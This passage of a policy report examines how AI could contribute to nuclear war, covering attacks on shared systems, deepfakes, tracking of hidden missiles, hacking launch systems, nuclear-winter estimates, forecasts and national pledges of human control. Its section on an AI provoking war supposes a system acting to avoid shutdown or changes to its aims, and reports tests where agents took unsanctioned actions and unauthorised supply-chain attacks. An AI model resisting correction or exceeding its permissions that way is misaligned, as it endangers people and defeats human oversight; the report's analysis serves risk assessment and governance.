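The danger discussed so far comes from people who consult AI and trust it too much. AI could also contribute to a launch from outside the chain of command, even if no government gave software any say over nuclear weapons. An enemy might use it to forge evidence, find hidden missiles, hack a launch system or attack equipment that nuclear and conventional forces share. An AI system might also provoke a war for purposes of its own.

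The table ranks these five routes by the strength of the public evidence that they could lead to nuclear use. The most dangerous route may not be the one with the best evidence, because governments keep so much secret, especially about hacking.

| Route, strongest evidence first | Best evidence | Main reason for doubt | Part played by generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state misreads an attack on a shared system | Drone strikes have disabled nuclear-capable bombers and hit a warning radar | No state has responded with nuclear weapons | Small |
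| Forged evidence deceives leaders | AI forgeries reached national television during fighting between India and Pakistan | No AI forgery is known to have changed a leader's nuclear decision | Large |
| A state fears for its hidden missiles and fires early | The fear already influences which weapons states build | Specialists expect the larger forces to survive | Small |
| Hackers break into a launch system | AI models can break into simulated company networks | Launch systems are isolated and need people to act | Potentially large |
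| An AI provokes a war | Models have exceeded their instructions in tests | No known system has tried to start a war | Central |

### Attacks on shared systems

American early warning satellites detect conventional missile attacks as well as nuclear ones, and their warnings can trigger missile defences. An enemy in a conventional war would therefore have a conventional military reason to blind them. But blinding them would also deprive Washington of part of its warning of a nuclear attack, and Washington could not rule out that this was the enemy's purpose.

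Kimball also fears such misreadings, and AI could make them more likely. In a paper for SIPRI (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer argue that the danger is greatest when both sides believe AI makes attacks on shared systems more effective, because the attacker is then more willing to try one and the victim is quicker to fear the worst.

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence. According to *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026), Ukraine sent 117 drones to attack airfields across Russia in June 2025. Ukraine seems to have been targeting the long-range aircraft that launch cruise missiles at it, but an estimated 10 to 13 of the bombers it disabled could also carry nuclear weapons. Some Russian experts raised the possibility of a nuclear response, and some military bloggers called for one, but officials did not clamour for one. Ukrainian drones have also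 hit a radar that serves Russia's early warning system, according to SIPRI.

Russia had revised its nuclear doctrine in 2024 to put more emphasis on air attacks, explicitly including drones, as possible grounds for nuclear use. Its restraint is therefore somewhat reassuring. But Russia still had its missile submarines and silos, so losing a dozen bombers did not threaten its ability to retaliate. A state with a few dozen weapons at a handful of bases would have more to fear from a similar raid.

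AI played a modest part in these strikes. Ukraine had used it to train the drones to recognise parked bombers, but such software only classifies images, and a drone steered entirely by a person could do the same damage.

India and Pakistan have much less time to interpret an attack. During their fighting in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance and target recognition. One strike hit an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead, according to Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. The adviser had an interest in making the attack sound reckless, but even several minutes would have been too short for much consultation.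 Su and colleagues think the experience gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to speed up its nuclear response.

A fault can also look like an attack. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan did not retaliate, but the two countries were not fighting at the time. If the same thing had happened during their conflict in May 2025, Pakistan might have found it much harder to recognise as an accident.

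Cyberattacks are even more ambiguous, because the victim may not know who is responsible or what else the intruder has accessed. Wan notes that cyber operations during the war in Ukraine have affected satellite infrastructure and triggered false missile alarms. States have little shared experience of such incidents, so an operation the attacker considers minor may look like an act of war to the victim. The victim may also treat several small intrusions as one large attack.

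American plans may link conventional and nuclear forces more closely. The Pentagon's scheme for connecting sensors and commanders across the armed services, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, has five priorities, one of which is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), AI is central to the scheme's analysis of incoming information. A shared network could give a president more routes for sending orders if an enemy destroyed some. But it would also give an enemy in a conventional war more reason to attack equipment that nuclear forces depend on.

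### Forged evidence

Forgeries are most dangerous when they can't be checked against sensor data. Analysts could disprove a fake video of a missile launch if satellites had detected no heat, but they couldn't use satellites or radar to disprove a fake recording of a rival leader telling generals to prepare a strike. Generative AI makes such recordings cheap to produce. It can also rewrite one false report in hundreds of different styles, so that an analyst, or a model summarising the reports, mistakes the versions for independent sources.

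Hoaxes caused trouble between nuclear states before AI could clone a voice. In November 2008, during the terrorist attack on Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war. Pakistan reportedly put its air force on high alert for about a day. India said its minister had made no such call. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister responded to a fabricated news story about an Israeli nuclear threat against his country by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too.

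The May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan is the best-documented case involving generative AI. On the first night, a fake video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting that India had shot down two Pakistani jets. The video reached prime-time television debates before fact-checkers exposed it, according to The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict*. Other fakes showed the two countries' prime ministers admitting defeat. According to South Asian Voices, chatbots such as Grok added to the confusion by giving wrong or misleading answers.

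Much of the false material did not need AI. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War Between India and Pakistan* (2025) examined 437 posts, of which 179 came from verified accounts and only 73 carried a user-written correction. Many used old footage from other conflicts or video game scenes edited to look like air strikes. Major Indian channels broadcast unverified claims as breaking news. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) describes a cycle in which social media and the national press reinforced each other, and some false claims received millions of views.

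None of these accounts identifies a leader who made a military decision because of a forgery. They document what people posted and broadcast, not what leaders believed. Governments could also have checked some of the claims easily. RUSI's *Operation Sindoor and India-Pakistan’s Escalated Rivalry in Cyberspace* mentions a claim that Pakistani hackers had disabled 70% of India's power grid, which Indian officials could have disproved by calling the grid's operators.

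Even so, India's most senior military officer said that the armed forces had spent 15% of their time countering fake news, according to a press report that Wan cites. Wan thinks that disinformation could easily have turned the crisis into a longer conflict. This is speculative but plausible, since television reports of great victories make it harder for a government to accept a ceasefire.

Singer makes a stronger claim in his AI Frontiers article, writing that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. He names no specific case, and sharing a false picture is much less serious than putting nuclear forces on alert. But the defence minister's tweet shows that a false report can prompt a nuclear threat.

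Once leaders know that anyone can fake a voice, they may also dismiss a genuine message meant to calm them. A dedicated line between military headquarters protects well against this because outsiders cannot easily use it. Indian and Pakistani officers used such a line to agree on a ceasefire in May 2025.

The forgeries continued after the fighting stopped. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organisation, traced a stream of fake videos, quotes and letters to accounts on X that appeared to be run from Pakistan. One of the videos showed India's air chief criticising the government for buying Indian-made jets, hours after one had crashed at an air show. Constant exposure to fakes might make officials more sceptical, but it also gives forgers a chance to learn which ones people believe.

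### Finding hidden missiles

If AI could reliably find submarines and mobile launchers, it could tempt a state to strike first, as Shanahan warns. The likelihood depends on which weapons the state relies on.

 

Officials and experts tend to worry about the weapons their own side depends on. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which warns that AI, better sensors and underwater drones threaten America's missile submarines. The report recommends adding missiles carried on road vehicles. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in 2018 that China and Russia were increasingly worried about these missiles being tracked.

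Submarines are hard to find because light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater. Sound travels much further, so navies mostly hunt by listening for a submarine's noise with passive sonar. AI can help to pick out a faint engine from the sounds of ships, waves and whales, but it cannot recover a sound that never reached the microphone. Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* examined AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI-enhanced passive sonar offered a real but incremental improvement. Sanchez concludes that none of these technologies poses a meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that can survive today. Better software may change the size of the improvement in sonar.

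An attacker would also have to find nearly all the submarines at once. Take some invented figures. A state has eight missile submarines at sea, and the attacker has an 80% chance of locating each one at the right moment. If the chances are independent, the attacker finds all eight with a probability of:

0.8⁸ ≈ 17%

A state with only one submarine on patrol, as Britain normally has, would face the full 80%. The calculation somewhat overstates the larger fleet's safety, because a breakthrough in sonar would make every submarine easier to find at the same time. But one surviving submarine may be enough to deter an attack. Glaser (2025) notes in *The End of MAD?* that tens or low hundreds of weapons could do catastrophic damage, and a single American missile submarine can carry about 90 warheads.

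Mobile launchers on land present a different problem, because an attacker who finds one must keep track of it. If a launcher drives at speed *v* for a time *t* after the last sighting, it could be anywhere within an area of up to:

π(*vt*)²

A mobile missile launcher travelling at 40 km an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 35 square km five minutes after it was last seen, and 1,260 square km after half an hour. Cutting the time between sightings to a sixth therefore cuts the search area to a thirty-sixth, though roads and terrain make the actual areas smaller. AI can shorten that time by finding vehicles in satellite images faster than people can. A long-range missile still takes about half an hour to arrive, so the attacker would need to follow the launcher throughout the flight and redirect the missile, or strike from much closer.

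The defender can make its mobile missiles harder to track by using tunnels and decoys, or by moving them when no satellite is overhead. AI could also help the defender plan those movements. MacDonald (2023) argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that scholars have vastly underestimated how hard the launchers are to track because they implicitly assumed that states would operate them badly.

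*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI-based intelligence may make it much easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines. Specialist studies are better evidence about the next few years, because they examine what particular sensors can detect. Glaser, introducing a set of these studies, concludes that America's prospects of limiting the damage from a nuclear war by destroying its rivals' forces are "poor and declining". SIPRI also expects key parts of technologically advanced states' forces to survive in the near term, but thinks that smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

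A government could still act on a mistaken fear, though no state has fired a nuclear weapon because it feared losing it. There is some evidence that fear affects what states build. Chernavskikh and Palayer think China's nuclear expansion is probably due in part to worry about advanced American conventional weapons. Fear might also lead a state to adopt launch on warning, which would expose it to the false alarms described earlier. Su and colleagues quote a retired Chinese missile officer who said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed, but they add that nobody has directly linked AI to these efforts.

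Generative AI would play only a small part, perhaps by helping to combine the tracking results with other intelligence.

### Breaking into a launch system

Hacking a launch system is the most familiar fear about AI and nuclear weapons, and several barriers make it difficult. They vary between countries, and governments do not publish the details, but in general they work like this:

| Barrier | How it protects the weapons | How modernisation may change it |
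|---|---|---|
| Isolated networks | An intruder cannot reach them from the public internet | Links to conventional forces and commercial systems may create indirect connections |
| Old equipment | It runs little code and few outsiders know it well | New equipment is more complex, but engineers can give it stronger security |
| Coded locks | A weapon will not arm without the right code | Little changes if the locks stay separate from the network |
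| Two-person procedures | No one can launch alone, and each person checks the order | Protection falls if software replaces a person or performs the checks for both |

The United States used eight-inch floppy disks in one of its nuclear command networks until 2019. The simplicity of such equipment helps protect a system, but spare parts run out and few engineers still understand the equipment. Replacing it is therefore sensible and need not make the system easier to hack. The Federation of American Scientists report notes that proposals to use commercial systems in future NC3 raise new problems of regulation and reliability. Kimball warns that adding AI could also give an enemy more places to attack.

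Networks isolated from the internet can still be attacked. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control network had no internet connection, probably because someone carried it in on a portable drive. But Stuxnet only had to make machines malfunction, whereas an intruder trying to cause an American launch would have to produce an order that passed the crews' checks and then get people to turn their keys.

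The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that two leading models had compromised its hardest simulated company network. A company network is a weak guide to a launch system, which has fewer connections, more specialised equipment and final steps that are physical. AISI has also said that its test networks lack active defenders, whereas a nuclear command has staff watching for intruders. The result is more relevant to the companies that supply nuclear forces, because they have ordinary office networks.

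An intruder might find it easier to corrupt information than to launch a missile. Chernavskikh and Palayer describe three kinds of attack on military AI. The first makes a system misjudge a threat, for example through the data poisoning described earlier. The second extracts secrets, such as the location of key sites, and the third shuts the system down when people need it. Coded locks would not protect against false data that persuaded a president to give a genuine order.

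AI can also help defenders. The Federation of American Scientists lists finding software flaws among the safer uses of AI for nuclear forces. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that AI could improve cybersecurity but warns that an adversary could use AI to threaten command and control. Being able to examine their own systems before an attack gives defenders an advantage, but repairing equipment in a missile field or submarine may take much longer than finding the flaw.

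No publicly known intrusion has come close to causing a nuclear launch, but a government would probably keep a serious intrusion secret.

### An AI that provokes a war

In the last route, an AI system acts on its own aims, without a hostile state directing it. Developers train AI systems rather than writing out their goals, so a system may learn aims that nobody intended. If it expected people to shut it down or change those aims, it might try to weaken or distract them by provoking a war between two nuclear states. It could do this without launch codes. For example, it could forge messages, leak real secrets, or attack a shared network and let each government blame the other.

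Evidence supports the first step, that AI systems sometimes do things nobody authorised. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber test. It also found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people will install. Neither finding concerned nuclear weapons, and breaking rules to finish a task is very different from planning a war.

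Critics make a good case that an AI system that wanted to keep running would have a strong reason to prevent a nuclear war. It would depend on chips, electricity and cooling, all of which people make and repair, and a war could destroy much of this. It would probably also have safer ways to gain influence, such as making money or being useful to powerful people.

That answer is weaker if the system predicts that the war will stay limited and far from the computers it runs on, or if robots can one day maintain its power supply. It also assumes that the system plans well. An AI could provoke a war without aiming to, just as GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear launches in Touchent's game because the task rewarded only control of a resource. A system told to protect a country's networks might attack a rival's during a crisis because its instructions didn't tell it to consider how the rival would react.

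This version seems more plausible than a deliberate plot, and it requires only a capable system with broad permissions and a badly chosen goal. Governments could guard against it without settling what goals AI systems have, because an AI would have to deceive people or interfere with military systems to provoke a war. Protected hotlines, independent sensors and separate nuclear networks would help against an AI as they would against a human enemy.

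## Would the result threaten civilisation, and how likely is it?

Any of these routes could lead to a nuclear explosion, and many warnings about AI assume that much worse would follow. The Nobel laureates who met in Rome called their declaration *Humanity at the Threshold*. Whether that title is justified depends on how far a war would spread and how much its smoke would reduce harvests.

"Catastrophe" can refer to at least five outcomes. The table's death tolls for the two kinds of war come from 2022 simulations by climate, crop and fishery scientists led from Rutgers University.

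| Outcome | Meaning | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| One nuclear use | A single weapon explodes | The Hiroshima bomb killed roughly 70,000 to 140,000 people |
| Regional war | India and Pakistan, for example, use 100 to 500 weapons | 27 to 164 million people die in the attacks |
| General war | The United States, Russia and others use thousands of weapons | About 360 million people die in the attacks |
| Collapse of civilisation | Most countries lose the government, trade and industry that keep their people alive | Possibly billions of deaths, with no agreed threshold |
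| Human extinction | Nobody survives | About 8 billion deaths |

### From burning cities to famine

A nuclear war could kill more people by starvation than by blast, fire and radiation. Soot from burning cities could cool the whole planet, an effect known as nuclear winter. The process would go like this:

1. The heat of each explosion sets fire to buildings kilometres away. The blast starts more fires among the rubble, though it also blows some out.
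2. Where there is enough to burn and the weather allows, the fires merge into a firestorm, which drives a column of hot air upwards.
3. The column carries soot with it. Rain soon washes out soot in the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. Sunlight warms the soot and lifts it higher.
4. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight. Land cools quickly, the oceans cool more slowly, and rainfall changes within about two weeks.
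5. Crops grow slowly or die of cold, mostly in the middle and high latitudes of the northern hemisphere.
6. Governments stop exporting food, and countries that cannot feed themselves starve.

The Rutgers team started at step four. It assumed a quantity of soot in the stratosphere, ran a climate model, and used the results to drive models of crops and fisheries. These are its estimates:

| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons and yield of each | Killed in the attacks | Without food after two years |
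|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last describes a general war, in which farmland cools by almost 15°C at worst and the world's crops provide about 90% fewer calories three to four years later.

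The famine estimates depend heavily on how people respond. The team assumed that all international trade in food stops, that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock, and that each country keeps as many people as possible alive while the rest get nothing. In the smallest war, much of the food shortage comes from the end of trade. The team calculated that stopping trade without a war would leave 5.2% of the 2010 population unfed, or about 350 million people. That is more than the 255 million in the first row, where the grain diverted from livestock makes up for some of the loss.

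Trade also matters in the larger regional wars. Even with 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if countries shared it equally worldwide, gave people all the crops that livestock now eat and ended household waste. Nobody expects that much cooperation after a nuclear war, but the same amount of soot could leave anywhere from nobody to 2.5 billion people without food, depending on how countries respond. With 150 million tonnes, even these measures would not be enough.

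The models also leave out factors that could lower or raise the toll. Farmers might switch to hardier crops, and factories might make food that needs no sunlight, which could lower it. Shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, and the extra ultraviolet light reaching crops through a damaged ozone layer could raise it.

### The dispute over soot

Scientists disagree most about steps two and three, which determine how much soot gets into the stratosphere. In 2018 modellers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war in which India and Pakistan use 100 small weapons. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but most of it never reached the stratosphere, so the climate changed much less than in earlier studies. When the modellers started with 5 million tonnes high in the atmosphere, they got roughly the same cooling as other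 studies.

Both sides broadly agree on what the soot would do once it was high in the atmosphere. Critics of the Los Alamos work objected that it had modelled the fire in an American suburb, where there is much less to burn than in a dense city centre. In 2020 a team at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory found that either outcome was possible, depending largely on how much fuel the fires had.

Congress asked the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the evidence. The review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025), came out in June 2025. The review committee did no modelling and did not estimate the cooling or deaths from any particular war, so neither side can cite the review as support. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as still divided after its release.

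The committee explained why the estimates differ so much. Fires in older cities may be a poor guide to fires in modern ones, which are built from different materials. Researchers know little about how rubble burns, how well firefighters could work after an attack, or how much soot rain would remove. The fires and people's response to the damage are the most uncertain parts, and every step between them adds more uncertainty.

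The National Academies committee also criticised earlier studies for assuming that a war would involve tens of thousands of large warheads, which no longer matches the world's arsenals, or that a country would fire everything it had. The committee thinks a country is more likely to use about half. It proposed four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The Rutgers team's general war uses more than twice as many weapons as the largest of these scenarios. But halving the number of weapons would not necessarily halve the harm, because once the smoke is thick enough, adding more blocks little extra sunlight. In the team's results, about three times as much soot leaves only twice as many people without food.

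### Collapse and extinction

These models estimate how many calories would be available, but none simulates the collapse of civilisation, which would also depend on whether governments could still ration food, banks settle payments and engineers keep the power on. The National Academies committee warned that damage to supply chains, finance and communications could spread far beyond the places attacked, but it could not say how far. A general war that killed 360 million people and destroyed the capitals of the largest economies would very probably wreck those countries, with or without nuclear winter. The effect on the rest of the world would depend much more on the soot from the fires.

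Even the most severe simulation does not predict extinction. About 1.4 billion of its 6.7 billion people still have food after two years, or roughly a billion if everyone killed in the attacks would otherwise have had food. Australia could grow enough wheat for its people and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries, but both might face large numbers of refugees.

Researchers at RAND reached a similar conclusion in 2025 after examining whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They began with the hypothesis that no scenario would conclusively lead to extinction, and tried to disprove it. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, explained their reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Even if AI could fire every nuclear weapon in the world, people are too numerous and too widely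 scattered for the explosions to kill them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland. The fires would also produce less soot than the asteroid impact that probably wiped out the dinosaurs. The team considered pandemics a bigger threat, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*.

The RAND team argued that an AI system could cause human extinction only if it had that goal, controlled important physical systems, deceived people about its plans and could keep running without them. A language model could help start a war without meeting any of these conditions, for example by leaving a caveat out of a briefing. The study is therefore good evidence against claims that AI could end humanity through nuclear war, but it has little bearing on whether AI could contribute to a war that kills billions.

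### What a third of researchers agreed with

In a survey of language-technology researchers in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, 36% agreed or weakly agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI or machine learning systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". The survey is the source of another common claim, that a third of AI researchers fear a "nuclear-level catastrophe". Stanford's AI Index, a yearly review of the field, shortened the survey's wording to that phrase in 2023, and news reports repeated it.

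The question used nuclear war only as a measure of harm, so someone who feared an engineered disease but thought AI would never be involved with nuclear weapons could agree. The words "plausible" and "could" also made it easy to agree, since a researcher who put the chance at 1% might reasonably say yes. But some respondents commented that they would have agreed if the comparison had been less extreme.

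The sample was also small, with 327 people who had published at least two papers with the field's main professional association in three years, about 5% of those who qualified. Fewer than 120 people account for the 36%, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. The survey shows that serious worry about AI extended beyond a fringe of this field in 2022, but it is not evidence about AI and nuclear weapons.

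### How likely is a nuclear war?

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the largest survey of specialists on the risk of nuclear war. The survey covered 110 nuclear experts, 41 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) and 401 members of the American public. The main question was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045.

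| Group | Median estimate | Middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| The public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

Spread evenly over about 20 years, the experts' median is roughly 0.25% a year and the superforecasters' is 0.05%.

Nobody can yet tell which group is closer to the truth. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within months or a few years, and they may be no better than others at predicting something that has never happened. The experts know the subject but may have come to overrate the danger they work on. Most of them came from universities and think tanks, and very few were from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

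Earlier predictions help a little. In a 2005 survey of 79 specialists, the median estimate was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. No attack happened, but that estimate implied an 80% chance of none, so the outcome is only weak evidence against it.

Forecasters disagree even more about narrower questions. In March 2022 eight of them, all with excellent records, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest, according to figures from the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

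The best source on worse outcomes is a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median superforecaster put the chance that, by 2100, nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity at 4%, and the chance that they would cause extinction at 0.074%. The nuclear experts' medians were 8% and 0.55%, but there were only about a dozen of them. Both groups thought a war killing hundreds of millions was much more likely than extinction, in line with the RAND study.

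### How much of the risk comes from AI?

No survey has covered this question directly. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, asked skilled forecasters whether neural networks, the kind of software behind most modern AI, would become an essential part of nuclear command, control and communications by 2028. The median forecast was 20% for the United States and 15% for China, but adoption counted only if it became public by 2038. One forecaster thought China had a 70% chance of adopting the technology but only a 15% chance of that becoming public, which gives a forecast of about 10%. The low figures therefore partly reflect secrecy, and they don't measure whether the software would make war more likely.

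The 2024 survey is more relevant because it covered inadvertent detonations, in which a state wrongly concludes that it is under attack and fires in what it thinks is retaliation. People fear that AI could cause this by misleading a leader or speeding up a crisis. The median expert gave it a 1.3% chance by 2030, and the median superforecaster 0.1%. One expert wrote that reaching 2030 without such an event would suggest, among other things, that AI had not become too involved in decision-making.

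Williams and colleagues also asked how much each of six policies would reduce the chance of 10 million deaths. The median expert thought one of them, an "AI risk assessment", would cut the risk by 20%, as much as a review of each state's safeguards against accidental use and almost as much as a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis. The median superforecaster said 7%. Nobody thought it would increase the risk, but 22% of experts and 14% of superforecasters thought it would make no difference.

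AI's share of the risk could be larger than these figures of 20% and 7%, because an assessment might remove only some of the danger from AI. It could also be smaller, because participants may have reasoned that governments willing to assess AI would be more careful in general. Still, the answers show that in 2024 many specialists took AI seriously as a possible cause of nuclear war. They were less worried about missile submarines becoming easier to find, one of the routes discussed earlier. The median participant did not change their forecast when asked to assume this would happen.

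### Multiplying out the chain

Breaking the danger into steps shows where the uncertainty lies. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a grave crisis between nuclear-armed states, and a 1% chance that AI tips such a crisis into a nuclear use that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose also that the first use has a 30% chance of growing into a general war, and that a general war has a 30% chance of bringing down civilisation. The chance of collapse because of AI is then:

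0.01 × 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.000009, or about 1 in 110,000 a year

The next table changes one number at a time and keeps the other three fixed. The low and high guesses are also invented.

| Step | Low and high guess | Resulting chance of collapse a year |
|---|---|---|
| A grave crisis occurs | 0.5% to 5% | 1 in 220,000 to 1 in 22,000 |
| AI tips it into nuclear use | 0.01% to 10% | 1 in 11 million to 1 in 11,000 |
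| The first use grows into general war | 10% to 90% | 1 in 330,000 to 1 in 37,000 |
| General war brings down civilisation | 5% to 90% | 1 in 670,000 to 1 in 37,000 |

The most uncertain number is the chance that AI tips a crisis into nuclear use. The Cuban missile crisis is the only one of its kind in about 80 years, which suggests that the chance of such a crisis is roughly 1% a year, or a few per cent if lesser crises count. There is no similar record of how AI affects crises. Experiments show that language models can recommend nuclear strikes and that people sometimes follow bad advice from a machine, but nobody can convert those results into a probability for a real crisis.

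The chances of general war and of collapse are also very uncertain. In the 2024 survey, 56% of experts said any deliberate nuclear use would very probably lead to further exchanges, 16% thought escalation could be prevented, and the rest thought it unclear. The soot dispute makes the chance of collapse hard to judge. But because the example already puts each chance at 30%, raising either to 100% would only about triple the final result, and raising both would multiply it by about 11. The chance that AI tips a crisis could be a hundred times lower than 1% or ten times higher.

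The survey provides a rough check on the example. The median expert thought the AI assessment would lower the chance of 10 million deaths by 0.5 percentage points, and the median superforecaster thought 0.04 points, a more than tenfold difference between two well-informed groups. If those reductions were AI's whole contribution over 20 years, and the other numbers in the example were right, the experts' figure would imply about an 8% chance of AI tipping a crisis, and the superforecasters' figure 0.7%. Neither group gave such an estimate, and 10 million deaths is a lower threshold than general war.

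The true number could be negative if AI caught more false alarms than it caused, because it would then prevent some nuclear uses, as its supporters hope. The example also treats the steps as separate, although AI could affect several of them. A forged recording might start the crisis, and faster planning might help a single strike grow into a general war.

A chance of 1 in 110,000 can still matter because a nuclear war could kill so many people. The chance of a general war in the same example is higher, at about 1 in 33,000 a year. If such a war killed 5 billion people through famine, the average would be about 150,000 deaths a year. If the Los Alamos modellers were right and the only deaths were the 360 million from the attacks themselves, the average would be about 11,000.

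## What the proposals forbid and whether compliance could be checked

Governments can agree on limits without agreeing on how large the risk is, and most nuclear-armed states have already promised some. The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have each endorsed human control over nuclear weapons, in different words, but Israel and North Korea have not. Nobody outside the seven governments can yet check whether they are keeping their promises.

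### No launch by AI alone

The narrowest proposal would forbid machines from deciding to use nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up, recommended in 2021 that states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission, told ChinaTalk that people sometimes misstate its advice as "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications), which he called "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to greatly benefit early warning.

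Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a similarly narrow commitment in November 2024, when they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is political and has no legal force. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control." His wording may be slightly broader, since it also covers decisions such as moving warheads to their missiles.

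Neither statement limits advice. A leader who read only a language model's summary and then ordered a strike would have kept both promises.

In April 2023 US Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have barred federal spending on using any autonomous weapon that is not under "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. It defined meaningful control as a person's control over the choice of targets and the time, place and manner of use. Congress did not pass the bill, and it lapsed in January 2025.

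Congress did pass a milder provision. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 makes it American policy that AI must not undermine the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of" a president's nuclear decisions. It sets no penalty and cuts off no funding. "Execution" covers what happens after the president has decided, such as crews turning their keys, whereas the Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision itself. A state could follow both rules by having a person make the decision and people carry it out, and still leave all the analysis to software.

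### Control over what informs the decision

The United States, Britain and France went further in August 2022, in a joint paper for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

The word "informing" extends the promise to intelligence and warning. If a president's belief that missiles are coming depends on one assessment, producing that assessment is surely a critical action. But the three governments did not say which actions are critical, or how much a person must do to be involved. An analyst who skims a model's summary before forwarding it is involved in some sense, but it is unclear whether that would be enough.

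Other governments have since adopted the phrase, though it was dropped from some texts. According to Kimball, the original 2023 draft of an American-led declaration on military AI included it, but the current version does not. It reappeared in the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit in South Korea. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed that document.

In May 2026 the Trump administration gave its own version in a national report for that year's NPT conference, promising always to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The new sentence omits the 2022 text's words "all actions critical to". It may be meant as a plainer statement of the same policy, but it could also be less strict. Having one person somewhere in the process would arguably satisfy it, while the 2022 text required human control of every critical action.

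The table compares what the nine states have promised. The last column gives each state's position on a UN resolution, adopted in December 2025, about AI in nuclear command.

| State | Key words | Does the promise cover advice? | UN resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" (2026) | Yes | Against |
| Britain | "All actions critical to informing and executing" (2022) | Yes | Against |
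| France | The same words as Britain (2022) | Yes | Against |
| Russia | Human judgement has "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (2026) | Unclear | Against |
| China | "Human control over the decision to use" (2024) | No | Abstained |
| India | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" (2026) | Probably not | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Supports human control over "employment decisions"; endorsed the 2024 blueprint | Yes, through the blueprint | Abstained |
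| Israel | None | – | Against |
| North Korea | None | – | Against |

China made a broader but vaguer statement in a November 2025 white paper on arms control. It said people must "take the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". The statement concerns weapons in general and the danger that they act without orders, so it does not clearly cover software that prepares a briefing.

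The 2026 NPT conference could have replaced these separate statements with a common one, but it ended without an agreed outcome, as the previous two had.

### Targets and connections

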